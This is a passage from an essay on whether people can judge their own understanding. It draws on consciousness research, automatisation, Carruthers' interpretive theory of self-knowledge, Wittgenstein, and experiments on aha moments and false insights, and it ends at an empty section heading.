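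Such a store may not have to hold everything people need to solve a complex problem, although *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* (2024) objects that it is too small and short-lived to do so. Someone multiplying 17 by 45, for example, needs only one or two intermediate results in mind at a time, provided that unconscious processes carry out the steps in between.

Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later added an account of how the brain does this. When a signal is strong enough and the person attends to it, activity suddenly increases across a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They call this sudden increase ignition. A weaker signal fades without causing it.

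If ignition either happens or doesn't, people should rarely half-see things. Experiments on the attentional blink support this. People watch a rapid stream of letters for two targets, and often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. When they rate how visible the second target was, they mostly report seeing it clearly or not at all. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) counts this among the strongest evidence for ignition.

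A signal that people cannot report may still affect what they do. In 1998 Dehaene and colleagues flashed a number for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters, which made it invisible. People then judged whether a second, visible number was larger than five. They answered faster when both numbers were on the same side of five. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene later found the same effect with invisible numbers that people had never had to respond to, which suggests that they had not just learnt which button went with each number. So people seem to grasp something about what a symbol means without being able to report having seen it.

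In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared workspace theory with integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. Supporters of integrated information theory measure this ability by a quantity called phi, which they expect to be highest towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

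The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, ignite once when a picture appeared and again when it vanished, and synchronise briefly with areas specialised for faces or objects. The other side predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture did, with lasting synchrony between areas there.

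Both theories passed some of these tests and failed others. Using the electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, the researchers could tell whether a person was seeing a face or an object with about 70 per cent accuracy, even when the category was irrelevant to the person's task. Using those at the back of the cortex, they could do so with over 95 per cent accuracy. But they found no sign in the prefrontal cortex of which face or object it was, and little or none of which way it was facing, although people could clearly see both. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted responses both when a picture appeared and when it vanished, though ten electrodes elsewhere did. The planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory, but an exploratory one showed the brief link to the prefrontal cortex that workspace theorists expected. Integrated information theory passed the test of lasting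 activity but failed the test of lasting synchrony.

The consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. The consortium rejects the idea that people barely notice a picture vanishing, which would mean there was nothing to broadcast. It replies that the change to a blank screen clearly changed what people experienced, and workspace theorists had predicted a response to it.

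These results hardly affect the claim that people can report only what the brain broadcasts. Everyone saw the pictures clearly, so the experiment did not compare things that people could report with things that they couldn't. Ferrante and colleagues accept that they tested where and when the broadcast should occur, because a workspace is difficult to test directly. Workspace theorists could therefore move the workspace to another part of the brain and keep the rest of the theory, which makes it harder to refute. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests planned for non-human primates and mice. Neither project tests whether people can report what they understand about anything as complicated as the tides.

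If workspace theory is right, people cannot think about everything they understand about the tides at once. They can think about the near side, then the far side, then the Sun, but each thought replaces the last. A sense that it all fits together may enter the workspace too, but without the connections that would justify it. People should therefore be good at reporting the step they are working through, but to judge their whole understanding, they have to generalise from the few connections they happen to have tried.

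### Steps that drop out with practice

A child who is learning to read sounds out "c", "a" and "t", puts them together, and can report doing so. A few years later the child just sees the word, and finds it hard not to read it. In experiments that John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people took much longer to name the colour of ink when it spelled the name of a different colour. Psychologists call the change that comes with practice automatisation. The skill becomes faster, needs less attention and becomes harder to stop, and people lose awareness of its steps.

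David LaBerge and Jay Samuels argued in 1974 that automatisation allows readers to understand a text. Attention is limited, and a beginner who uses it on letters has little left for the meaning of the sentence. Three years later, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider showed how little control people have over a skill once it is automatic. Their subjects spent about two thousand trials practising searching for certain consonants among others. Then the researchers swapped the letters to look for with the letters to ignore. The subjects did worse than they had as beginners and took many hundreds of trials to recover, although they knew which letters they were now looking for.

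With practice, even understanding what a word means can take little attention. In 1976 Elizabeth Spelke, William Hirst and Ulric Neisser trained two students to write down dictated words while reading stories. After some weeks, the students read at their normal speed and understood the stories as well as before, but they remembered few of the dictated words and failed to notice when many words in a row belonged to one category. With more training, they could write down each word's category, such as "animal" for "dog", while they read.

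It is not always clear whether practice makes a step unconscious or removes it. In 1994 Marcus Raichle and colleagues scanned people's brains as they heard or saw nouns, such as "hammer", and said a suitable verb for each. Parts of the frontal cortex were more active than when people read nouns aloud. After less than 15 minutes of practice with the same list, this extra activity had largely disappeared, but it returned with a new list. The practised subjects were probably repeating the verbs they had given before instead of working them out again. Gordon Logan had argued in 1988 that tasks often become automatic this way, as people come to remember answers they previously had to work out.

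People find it hard to judge their own understanding of familiar material because they can recall an answer without going through the reasoning behind it. Someone who once worked out why there are two high tides, and now just recalls the answer, may or may not still be able to reconstruct the explanation. Someone who learnt the answer by heart never had the explanation. The answer comes to all of them immediately, so they can find out whether they can explain it only by trying. A novice who is still working through the steps has better evidence of where the difficulty lies.

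### Hearing the words but not the meaning

Practice cannot explain why people are unaware of steps they never took deliberately. English speakers who hear "Joe jumped until the bell rang" know that Joe jumped again and again. If he "jumped when the bell rang", he probably jumped once, and if he "slept until the bell rang", he didn't fall asleep repeatedly. Few people could state the rule behind these judgments, and no one taught it to them when they were children.

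The linguist Ray Jackendoff uses such examples to argue that meaning itself is unconscious. Zawidzki (2012), reviewing Jackendoff's *A User's Guide to Thought and Meaning*, points out that this extends an argument Noam Chomsky made about grammar. Speakers reliably judge which sentences are well formed without being conscious of the rules, so they must be using the rules unconsciously. Jackendoff holds that the same is true when they judge what follows from a sentence.

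On his account, the mind handles a sentence in several separate but linked forms, including its pronunciation, grammar and meaning. People are conscious of the pronunciation, either as sound or as inner speech. They also have feelings about the words, such as that the words came from them, are true or mean something. But they don't experience the meaning. "The form of the thought itself is not conscious," he told Tufts Now, in *Exploring the Thought Bubble*. Inner speech can still help people think, because when they attend to the words, the mind devotes more effort to the meaning linked with them and draws more conclusions from it.

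A sentence can feel meaningful without having a coherent meaning. Most English speakers accept "More people have been to Berlin than I have" when they first hear it, and realize that they can't say what it means only when they try. If Jackendoff is right, this is to be expected, because people are not conscious of the meaning itself and so can't check the feeling against it. They would have to test the sentence by trying to draw a conclusion from it or put it another way.

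Zawidzki finds the argument for unconscious meanings persuasive but doubts that Jackendoff has explained much. Jackendoff says people judge that a sentence fits a picture because the mind compares the meaning of one with the meaning of the other. This comes close to restating what people can do. It also seems to require a little person in the head who understands both, unless simpler brain processes can be shown to make the comparison.

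Another problem concerns Jackendoff's claim that people are indirectly conscious of thought through the sounds linked with it. Gross, reviewing *Language, Consciousness, Culture*, objects that sounds are linked with grammar just as closely, and nobody thinks that hearing a sentence makes people conscious of its grammar, even indirectly. Representing a sound also can't be enough for consciousness, since people process some sights and sounds without being conscious of them. Gross reports Jesse Prinz's suggestion that people must also attend to a sight or sound to be conscious of it. That would bring Jackendoff closer to the workspace theorists, who could agree that what the brain broadcasts is mostly sensory.

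### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that people are conscious only of sensations, images, inner speech and feelings. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he argues that they work out what they think from these, using the same faculty they use to work out what other people think, which psychologists call mindreading. When a friend frowns at a page and mutters "that can't be right", you conclude that she doubts what it says. You reach the same conclusion about yourself in the same way when you say those words silently. Carruthers calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory.

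Carruthers applies his theory to judgments, beliefs, decisions and intentions, but he thinks people know without interpretation what they are seeing, hearing or imagining, and also some feelings, such as currently wanting something. According to a review of *The Opacity of Mind*, his book on the theory, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a process is interpretive if it draws on information about a person's circumstances, behaviour or recent mental life. The review compares this with Gilbert Ryle's 1949 claim that people find out about themselves much as they find out about others. It notes that people could still know their own minds better than others do, because only they can hear their inner speech. Carruthers adds that more evidence doesn't always make people more accurate.

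Some of his evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* explains that surgeons did this to treat severe epilepsy in the second half of the twentieth century. In such patients, information about the left side of the visual field reaches only the right hemisphere, but the left hemisphere usually controls speech.

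In the best-known case, published in 1978, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a young man two pictures at once. Information about a chicken claw on the right went to his left hemisphere, and information about a snowy scene on the left went to his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to related pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he answered straight away that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel obviously went with the snow, but the hemisphere that produced his answer had no information about the snow, so he gave a reason that fit the chicken claw.

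Peters describes a similar case that Carruthers uses. When researchers flashed the instruction "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, he got up and explained that he wanted to fetch a Coke from the house. It seemed to him that he was reporting an intention. Carruthers concludes that feeling as if you are introspecting an intention is no evidence that you are, since this patient would have felt the same.

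One objection is that damaged brains may not show how intact ones work. The surgery removed the connection that would have carried the real reason to the speaking hemisphere, so the patient had to guess. A man who has lost his sight may guess what is in front of him and even believe that he sees it, but that doesn't mean sighted people are guessing. The objection seems right to the extent that the split-brain cases don't show that healthy people lack introspection. The cases still undermine one argument for introspection, that it feels as if we have it.

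Carruthers therefore puts more weight on experiments with healthy people. In a typical one, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of it. The experimenter reminds some of them that they had already agreed to take part, and has the others sign a form saying they are writing the essay freely. Afterwards, only the students who believe they had a free choice report being less opposed to the rise, or even in favour of it. The two groups' essays are equally good, so the students can't simply have been convinced by their own arguments.

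According to Carruthers, students who think they freely argued for something bad feel bad about it. When they reach the questionnaire, they try out possible answers and pick one that feels right because it makes what they did seem less bad. They then take this answer as a sign of what they believe. If they could directly observe that they still opposed the rise in tuition fees, they would know they were lying and should feel worse, but they feel better. Their answers also depend on the order of the questions. If the experimenter first asks how important tuition fees are, they say the issue doesn't matter much, although they rated it very important a few weeks earlier. They then report opposing the rise as strongly as before.

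The students might really have changed their minds as they answered. Carruthers thinks this unlikely, because nothing changes unless they get a chance to express an opinion, and he sees no plausible way for the question alone to create a new belief. His opponents can also say that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes know their thoughts directly. He replies that his opponents need to explain when each happens, and that many of the errors involve ordinary thoughts that people should have been paying attention to. His demand for an explanation is fair, but even if nobody has met it yet, the essay experiments cover a narrow range of cases, in which people have a motive to see themselves in a better light.

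A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's article raised a different difficulty. If I silently say "fees should not go up", I can infer that I believe this only if I have some reason to think that my inner speech usually matches my beliefs. I could hardly have learnt that without some other way to find out what I believe. Carruthers might answer that the mind is built to make the inference without anyone having checked that it is reliable, just as people trusted their eyes before anyone had studied vision.

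The theory also conflicts with the idea that people find out what they believe by considering the world. Carruthers objects that if I ask myself whether whales are mammals and the answer comes in inner speech, I still have to interpret it, and if it comes as a silent judgment, some inner sense would have to detect it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that people constantly reason from what they believe without first detecting that they believe it, so it is unclear why they would have to detect a belief before inferring that they hold it.

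If Carruthers is right, people judge whether they understand something much as a friend would, by how well they explain it and how hesitant they sound. Their main advantage is that they can also hear the explanations they never say aloud. A friend who could receive the same sensory evidence, and who knew as much about them, should judge equally well.

### Do people think they can see into their own minds?

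If self-knowledge is interpretation, people should notice themselves interpreting, as they do when a friend makes an ambiguous remark. According to Carruthers, they don't notice because mindreading relies on two simple rules. If people think they are in a certain mental state, they are in it, and if they think they are not, they are not. These rules are useful shortcuts for dealing with other people. But they leave no room for doubt when applied to oneself, so people accept their first interpretation and never look for another.

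He therefore expects people everywhere to assume that their minds are transparent to them. In unpublished pilot work by Clark Barrett, Shuar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon considered the case of Mary, who is just now deciding to go to the well. They thought that Mary must know she is deciding this, but that someone else, John, might not.

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Kozuch and Nichols (2011) tested the assumption in five experiments, mostly with American undergraduates. One experiment was based on two studies that Nisbett and Wilson had described, one with a dummy pill and electric shocks and the other with the word pair "ocean–moon". Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement.

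| What people judged | Their answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could pay close attention to his thoughts and still not know something about them (1–7) | That he was deciding, feeling happy and so on: 4.09 | Why he was: 5.34 |
| "I can usually see what leads me" to something (1–7) | To a decision: 5.47 | To an urge: 4.69 |
| The original subjects would have known what influenced them (1–7) | The pill: 5.23 | The word pair: 3.19 |
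| Players knew why they gave a stranger more money (1–6) | A webcam on the screen: 3.91 | A drawing of an eye on the screen: 2.71 |
| "I would know I was about to move" by the time the brain's movement area became active | Flexing a wrist at will: 68% yes | Recoiling from a picture of a spider: 19% yes |

People readily accepted that someone might not know why he felt an urge, or that a word could influence him unnoticed. But they expected to know what had led to a decision, which was too optimistic. They thought the volunteers in the shock experiment would have known that they attributed their symptoms to the pill, but few of the volunteers had reported this. Kozuch and Nichols suggest that people expect to be aware of a mental process whenever it seems rational. On this view, people would expect to know if a webcam had made them more generous, because that reaction makes sense, but not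 if a drawing had.

The studies were small, and half the people in the one about earlier experiments failed a comprehension check on the description. Many students would have heard of Freud, so the results may not apply to the Shuar. Still, the comparisons within each study all point the same way. They suggest a reason people trust their judgment of what they have understood, though nobody in these experiments was asked about that. Following an argument seems to be a rational process if anything is, so readers will probably expect to know whether it was the argument that convinced them.

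### Does thinking have a feel of its own?

Jackendoff and Carruthers assume that people are conscious only of sensations, images and feelings. Some philosophers think this leaves out the most obvious part of conscious thought, the experience of understanding. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) contains the standard example. Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the news in French. The same sounds reach both men, and we can suppose that they hear equally well. Yet listening is surely a very different experience for Jacques, because he understands what he hears. Strawson concludes that there is an experience of understanding in addition to the experience of the sounds.

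Jack and Jacques do seem to have different experiences, but the difference may be sensory even though they hear the same sounds. Jack hears French as a continuous stream, while Jacques hears separate words. If the newsreader describes a flood, Jacques may picture the water and worry about his sister, who lives nearby. He attends to the story, while Jack attends to the newsreader's tone of voice and gets bored. Opponents such as Prinz, and Carruthers writing with Bénédicte Veillet, argue that such differences are enough to explain the contrast. Jacques has these images and worries because he understands, but that doesn't mean that understanding is itself a further experience.

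Strawson's supporters can point out that Jacques's experience still seems to differ from Jack's when the news brings no images to mind and worries nobody, such as a report that a committee has postponed its decision. But Jacques, unlike Jack, would hear separate words, expect certain words to follow and feel that the sentence was going smoothly. Settling the matter would require two people who shared every sensation, image, feeling and shift of attention while only one of them understood, and nobody knows how to arrange that.

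Charles Siewert tries to avoid the problem by using examples of thoughts that come without words. In *The Significance of Consciousness* (1998), he describes a friend asking whether you have brought the book. For a moment you don't know which book she means, and then you suddenly realise. You can realise this without saying anything to yourself or picturing the book. Gross makes a similar point against Jackendoff. Someone searching for a counter-example to a claim in linguistics can truthfully report wondering whether there is one, although the words "I wonder whether there is a counter-example" never went through their head.

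These cases are hard to explain if people know their thoughts only by hearing them in inner speech. They are weaker evidence that the thoughts have a feel of their own. After your friend's question, you may briefly feel surprise, relief or guilt about leaving the book at home, and Carruthers could say that you know your thought by interpreting that feeling together with her question. It is also hard to be sure that you had no image at all, as Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists found.

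David Pitt argued in 2004 that each thought must feel different from every other, much as red looks different from green, because people can tell immediately what they are thinking. I don't have to work out that I am thinking about the tides and not about my lunch. But this argument will convince only people who already accept that we know our thoughts without interpretation. Carruthers would say that we interpret them too quickly to notice. Even someone who thinks the knowledge is direct could explain it by a reliable brain mechanism that works without any special feel.

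If Strawson and Pitt are right, people have a more direct way of knowing what they are thinking than Jackendoff or Carruthers allows. But they would learn only about their current thought, not about their lasting ability to understand. They could also be wrong about what they heard. If Jacques mishears "poisson", which means fish, as "poison", his experience of understanding may be just as strong.

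## Is the feeling of understanding a sign of understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has its own distinctive experience, but most people know the feeling that a puzzle has started to make sense. When they have it, they often stop rereading or tell a colleague not to explain any further. How far they should trust the feeling depends on how it relates to the ability to explain, infer and carry on correctly. It might be a conscious manifestation of that ability, or it might merely tend to occur when people acquire it.

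### "Now I can go on"

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write series of numbers. The pupil copies the digits from 0 to 9, and the teacher points out how they recur in the units and then in the tens. Eventually the pupil continues the series on his own, as we would. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil has to get before we can say he has mastered the system, and answers that nobody can state a limit. This may tempt us to say that the pupil is only applying his understanding when he writes the numbers, and that the understanding itself is a state of mind that produces them.

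Wittgenstein looks for that state in someone who understands in an instant. A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19 and 29 while B tries to find the rule, until B says "Now I can go on!" B may have been trying out formulas and found that n² + n − 1 gives every number so far. He may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just recognised the series. Or he may have had nothing in mind except a sensation of "that's easy!", perhaps with a quick breath, and then written 41.

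B may understand the series in all these cases, although they have no single thought or sensation in common. None of these thoughts or sensations is enough for understanding. The formula could occur to someone who has seen it on a blackboard but never learnt what to do with the n. A person can also feel ready to continue and then go wrong. The formula n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) gives the same first five numbers, because the long product is zero when n is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Someone who thought of this formula might feel just as relieved as B, but would write 161 as the sixth number, where B writes 41.

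Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has been taught to add 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. When he first said that he understood, he may have felt exactly as other pupils do.

Having a mental picture doesn't guarantee understanding. Wittgenstein points out that if the word "cube" brings a drawing of a cube to mind, we could easily imagine a method of projection on which the drawing fits a triangular prism. So the drawing doesn't rule out calling the prism a cube, though it seems to. Adding a picture of the right method of projection wouldn't help, because people could apply that picture in different ways too. Similarly, the reader of the chapter on tides may have a good picture of an ocean with two bulges and still think that the Earth's daily spin throws up the far one, which is wrong but consistent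 with the picture.

Feelings also last for a definite time, but understanding doesn't seem to. We can ask whether someone was in pain all day, or when the pain eased. But it would be odd to ask whether someone has understood the word "cube" continuously since yesterday, or whether a chess player knows the whole of chess during each move. In this respect, understanding resembles an ability.

Wittgenstein therefore advises us not to think of understanding as a mental process at all. If B is right to say "Now I can go on" when the formula occurs to him, the circumstances justify him, such as his having learnt algebra and used formulas like this before. Wittgenstein later calls B's words a signal, and says that we judge whether B used it correctly by what he does next. If B then gets stuck, we may say, depending on the case, that he was wrong or that he could have gone on a moment ago but no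 longer can. Someone trying to remember a tune may suddenly say "Now I know it", although the whole tune can hardly have gone through their head at that moment, and then break off after a few bars.

So the feeling has a smaller role than people tend to give it. B may well have a special experience when he sees how to go on, and it may prompt him to stop searching and pick up the pencil. By speaking, he also lets A know that no more numbers are needed. But the feeling can do all this without being what makes him understand.

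One objection is that this makes it mysterious why people are so often right when they say they understand. B speaks before he has written anything, so he can't be reporting his success. If nothing he is conscious of amounts to understanding, it seems a coincidence that he usually goes on correctly. Wittgenstein accepts that there is an empirical connection between thinking of the formula and continuing the series, but denies that B means "I am having an experience of a kind that usually leads to the right numbers". He did not pursue the question further because he thought philosophy should describe how we use words rather than explain things.

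There is a fairly ordinary explanation, however. Children learn to say "I can do it" among people who then ask them to do it and correct them when they fail. Whatever in B's brain enables him to continue may also cause the relief and the exclamation. In the same way, a yawn can be a good sign of tiredness, though nobody who yawns is describing how tired they are. Wittgenstein allows that people may explain what someone can do by a state of the brain, provided they can identify that state independently of what the person does. The objection does show that there is something to explain, but we need experiments to find out how often, and when, people are right.

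### Does understanding reveal itself?

Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, makes the much stronger claim that a person who understands is directly aware of what they understand. She takes understanding to be a grasp of structures, such as a car, a piece of music or somebody's character, rather than belief in separate statements. People can know things without knowing that they know them, but in her view "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". She calls this transparency. (Philosophers also use the word for a different claim, that people find out what they believe by considering the world.) If she is right, someone troubled by sceptical doubts can trust what they seem to understand more than almost anything else in their mind.

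Duncan Pritchard defends a weaker version, in which people who understand something must be able to find grounds for it by reflecting. He contrasts them with chicken sexers, workers who reliably tell male chicks from female ones. A chicken sexer may know that a chick is male without being able to give a reason for thinking so, whereas someone who understands why a cup spilled can explain that a knee knocked the table.

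Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, replies that understanding requires being right about what depends on what, and that people cannot tell by reflection alone whether they are right. A family may be convinced that faulty wiring burned down their house. They can explain how they think the fire started and say that replacing the cables would have prevented it. If the fire started some other way, they don't understand it, but it will seem just as clear to them.

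He also mentions causal illusions, including Simpson's paradox. Suppose a doctor compares 100 patients who took a drug with 100 who did not.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) | 17 of 20 recovered (85%) |
| Severe cases | 6 of 20 recovered (30%) | 28 of 80 recovered (35%) |
| All patients | 70 of 100 recovered (70%) | 45 of 100 recovered (45%) |

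A doctor who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the drug works. She can explain why patients who took it recovered more often, and predict what would happen if everybody took it. But the mild cases and the other cases each did slightly worse with the drug, which looks effective only because most of those who took it were mild cases. She could not discover this by reflecting on the bottom row. She grasps a false theory, and presumably feels the same as a colleague who grasps a true one.

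Her mistake does not quite refute Zagzebski, who said that people who understand are aware of it, not that everyone who feels they understand is right. Someone who is awake may know that they are awake, even though dreamers often can't tell that they are dreaming. A defender could say that the colleague is aware of understanding, while the doctor only seems to be. This defense saves the claim but makes it nearly useless to either of them, because if each reflects as hard as she can and finds the same clarity, neither has learned whether she understands.

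A direct counterexample would be someone who understands something without being aware of understanding it. Grimm thinks that infants are like this. In experiments by the psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues, babies between seven and ten months old saw a bean bag fly out from behind a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen, the babies looked longer if nobody was behind it than if somebody was. They seem to have worked out that a person must have thrown the bag, long before they could reflect on how they knew. Crows have reacted similarly to a stick that moved when no human was around to move it.

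Grimm counts this as real understanding, even though a baby knows nothing of mechanisms or laws, because requiring such knowledge would rule out too much. A cook whose eyes water understands that the onions are the cause, not the carrots or the time of day, without knowing any chemistry. Grimm doesn't object to reserving a special kind of understanding for people who can state their reasons. But such people are aware of their reasons because they can reflect, and they would be equally aware of their reasons for an ordinary piece of knowledge.

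I find the case of an anxious pupil more convincing than that of the babies, whose looking times are open to other interpretations.

A student who can answer every question about the tides, including ones her book never mentions, may still lack the feeling of understanding and tell her teacher that she is lost. People also make the opposite mistake. Someone may think they know what "relative motion" means and then discover that they don't. This is one of the cases that led Wittgenstein to ask whether we must know that we understand a word.

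### Feeling warmer

Psychologists have studied the feeling mostly with puzzles, where they can check the answer. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) tested whether people can feel themselves approaching a solution. Some of their problems were routine, such as factorising 16y² − 40yz + 25z². Others seemed to need a sudden insight. In one, people had to work out on which day water lilies covered half a lake, given that their area doubled every day and they took 60 days to cover the whole lake (the answer is day 59). Every 15 seconds, people marked a line running from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the answer.

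With algebra problems, people tended to feel gradually warmer during the last minute before they found the solution. With insight problems, their warmth ratings hardly rose until they had the answer. This difference was only a tendency. When the psychologists compared how steeply the ratings rose for the two kinds of problem, the average gamma was .35, which means that the algebra problem showed the steeper rise in about two pairs out of three. They could use the ratings of only 39 of their 73 students, because the others hadn't solved enough problems slowly enough.

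In an earlier experiment, Janet Metcalfe found that people's ratings of how close they felt to a solution rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before 78 per cent of their correct solutions. The ratings rose more gradually before wrong answers, so a growing sense of progress on these puzzles suggested that the answer would be wrong.

Before they started, the students also ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. The average gamma between their rankings and their results was .40 for algebra but only .08 for insight problems, which is no better than chance. Metcalfe and Wiebe then ranked the problems by how many students had solved each one. This ranking predicted a student's results much better than the student's own ranking did, with gammas of .60 for algebra and .77 for insight problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students, who didn't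 know how everyone else had done. Still, if they had any private information about which insight problems they would solve, it was of very little use to them.

The results fit what people told Maier after solving his two-cord problem, that the idea had just dawned on them. But people who report an insight have not always had the sudden rise in warmth. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* describes an experiment in which people watched magic tricks and tried to work out how the magician did them. They reported using insight on 29 per cent of the trials. Their warmth ratings on those trials were no different from their ratings on the others, though they were more confident of their answers and more often right.

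### Are sudden solutions better?

The feeling of insight can still be informative once it arrives, even though people cannot feel it coming. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) tested this in four experiments with different kinds of puzzle. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had about 15 seconds to find a word that goes with all of them ("apple"). They pressed a button as soon as they had an answer, then gave it and said whether it had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out.

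Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, a Drexel University press release, that 94 per cent of sudden answers to the word puzzles were correct, compared with 78 per cent of answers that people had worked out. With scrambled pictures of objects, the figures were 78 and 42 per cent.

Salvi and her colleagues suggest that an insight enters consciousness only when the unconscious work is finished, while people who work consciously can stop early and guess. This fits their finding that, when people failed to solve a puzzle, those who worked consciously tended to give a wrong answer, while those who relied on insight tended to run out of time. Many wrong answers came late. In the word puzzles, 34 per cent of answers in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of earlier ones.

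Hardly anyone who blurts out a guess as time runs out will call it an insight, so the guesses end up among the answers that people "worked out". Careful working-out may therefore be more accurate than the average for these answers suggests. People also chose the label after thinking of the answer, and may have been readier to call it an insight if they felt sure of it. To that extent, the experiments show that people's confident answers are more often correct than their doubtful ones. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* found that insight and accuracy went together even on routine problems, but the data cannot distinguish a special way of solving problems from a feeling that merely accompanies correct answers.

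An answer that comes with a feeling of insight can also be more likely to be right than other answers and still probably be wrong. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 400 people attempted three kinds of puzzle. On all three, answers that came as sudden insights were again correct more often than the others. But on the hardest kind, only 38 per cent of the sudden answers were correct, against 19 per cent of the others.

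Puzzles like these may make the feeling look more reliable than it is, because their answers are easy to check. Once "apple" comes to mind, it takes a second to see that crab apple, pineapple and apple sauce are all real things, and the feeling may partly come from that check. If it suddenly seems obvious to a reader why there is a bulge on the far side of the Earth, the reader has no such quick test and has to try the explanation on new questions. *The Aha! Glow* (2026) reports that in creative tasks with many acceptable answers, insight biases people's judgments of how good their ideas are.

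### Insights about the wrong thing

If people use the feeling to decide what to believe, it should be possible to mislead them by producing it in some other way. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tried this with 300 people, using statements that each contained an anagram. Warren (2019) describes the experiment in *Eureka moments have a “dark side”*. There were 26 statements, half of them false, including "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea" (they belong to Australia). People had 20 seconds to unscramble the word before they saw the solution. They then said whether they had had an aha moment and rated how true the statement was.

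Participants solved about 60 per cent of the anagrams, and rated the statements they had completed as truer than the ones they hadn't, whether or not the statements were true. They gave still higher ratings when they also had an aha moment, which happened on 39 per cent of trials. Solving an anagram in a statement about who owns the Cocos Islands is no evidence that the statement is true, so people seem to have mistaken their success with the anagram for success in recognising a true statement.

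Part of this has a simpler explanation. The anagrams were words from the statements themselves, so the two tasks were somewhat related. Someone who already thinks that the islands are Indonesian will solve the anagram of "Indonesia" more easily, and will also rate the statement as truer.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, partly answered this by randomly assigning people to see hard-to-prove claims, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with or without anagrams. On a scale from 1 to 12, people who had to solve an anagram rated the claims' truth at 6.6 on average, compared with 5.8 for people who saw the complete claim. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the averages were 6.8 and 6.2. However, they excluded many more people from the anagram groups, because they removed anyone who solved no anagrams or had no aha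 moments.

A further experiment had more evenly sized groups. People who completed a claim by solving an anagram and judged it straight away rated it 6.9 out of twelve on average. Those who solved the anagram first and saw the claim ten seconds later rated it 6.0, the same as people who judged the claim before doing any anagram. The researchers concluded that the insight and the claim have to coincide. But the people who waited had also solved their anagrams without seeing the unfinished claim. Completing a claim oneself may make it more convincing, with or without a delay. The effect was also small, at less than one point.

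Other researchers have produced false insights about the answer itself. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people read lists of related words, such as "memorial", "statue" and "tribute", and then tried to solve anagrams, some of which looked like a word that belonged on the list. For example, someone who had read that list might suddenly see "monument" in MEMUNOMT, although the letters spell "momentum". People reported many more false aha moments with such anagrams than with others. These felt weaker than true insights, so the strength of the feeling still gave some indication of whether the answer was right. But someone who has only one such feeling, with nothing to compare it to, may find it hard to tell which kind it is.

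### Informative and easy to exploit

It can seem contradictory that sudden answers are usually right and that a scrambled word can make a false claim more convincing. Both can be true because a sign is only as good as the conditions in which people use it. Its value depends on how often the feeling comes with right answers and how often with wrong ones:

odds of being right, given the feeling = odds beforehand × (chance of the feeling if right ÷ chance of the feeling if wrong)

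Suppose that half of a person's ideas are right, and that the feeling of understanding accompanies 80 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The feeling is then four times as likely with a right idea as with a wrong one, so it raises the chance that an idea is right from 50 to 80 per cent, and the person would be foolish to ignore it.

Now suppose the ideas come from someone who knows how to make wrong ideas feel right, so that the person judging them has the feeling with 80 per cent of the wrong ideas as well as 80 per cent of the right ones. The feeling no longer changes the odds, and an idea that feels right has only a 50 per cent chance of being right. If nine out of ten ideas from this source are wrong, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The person judging the ideas would feel the same in all three situations, and could find out which one they were in only by checking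 some of the ideas in another way.

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) propose that people rely on insight as a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence. This would usually serve them well, since nobody has time to review the evidence for everything. It would also explain why people can be misled without being stupid. When they complete the sentence about the Cocos Islands, they really have worked something out, but they are mistaken about what it was. Similarly, Jackendoff's meaningless sentences produce a feeling of meaning that is accurate for nearly everything else people hear.

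### Should inquirers rely on it?

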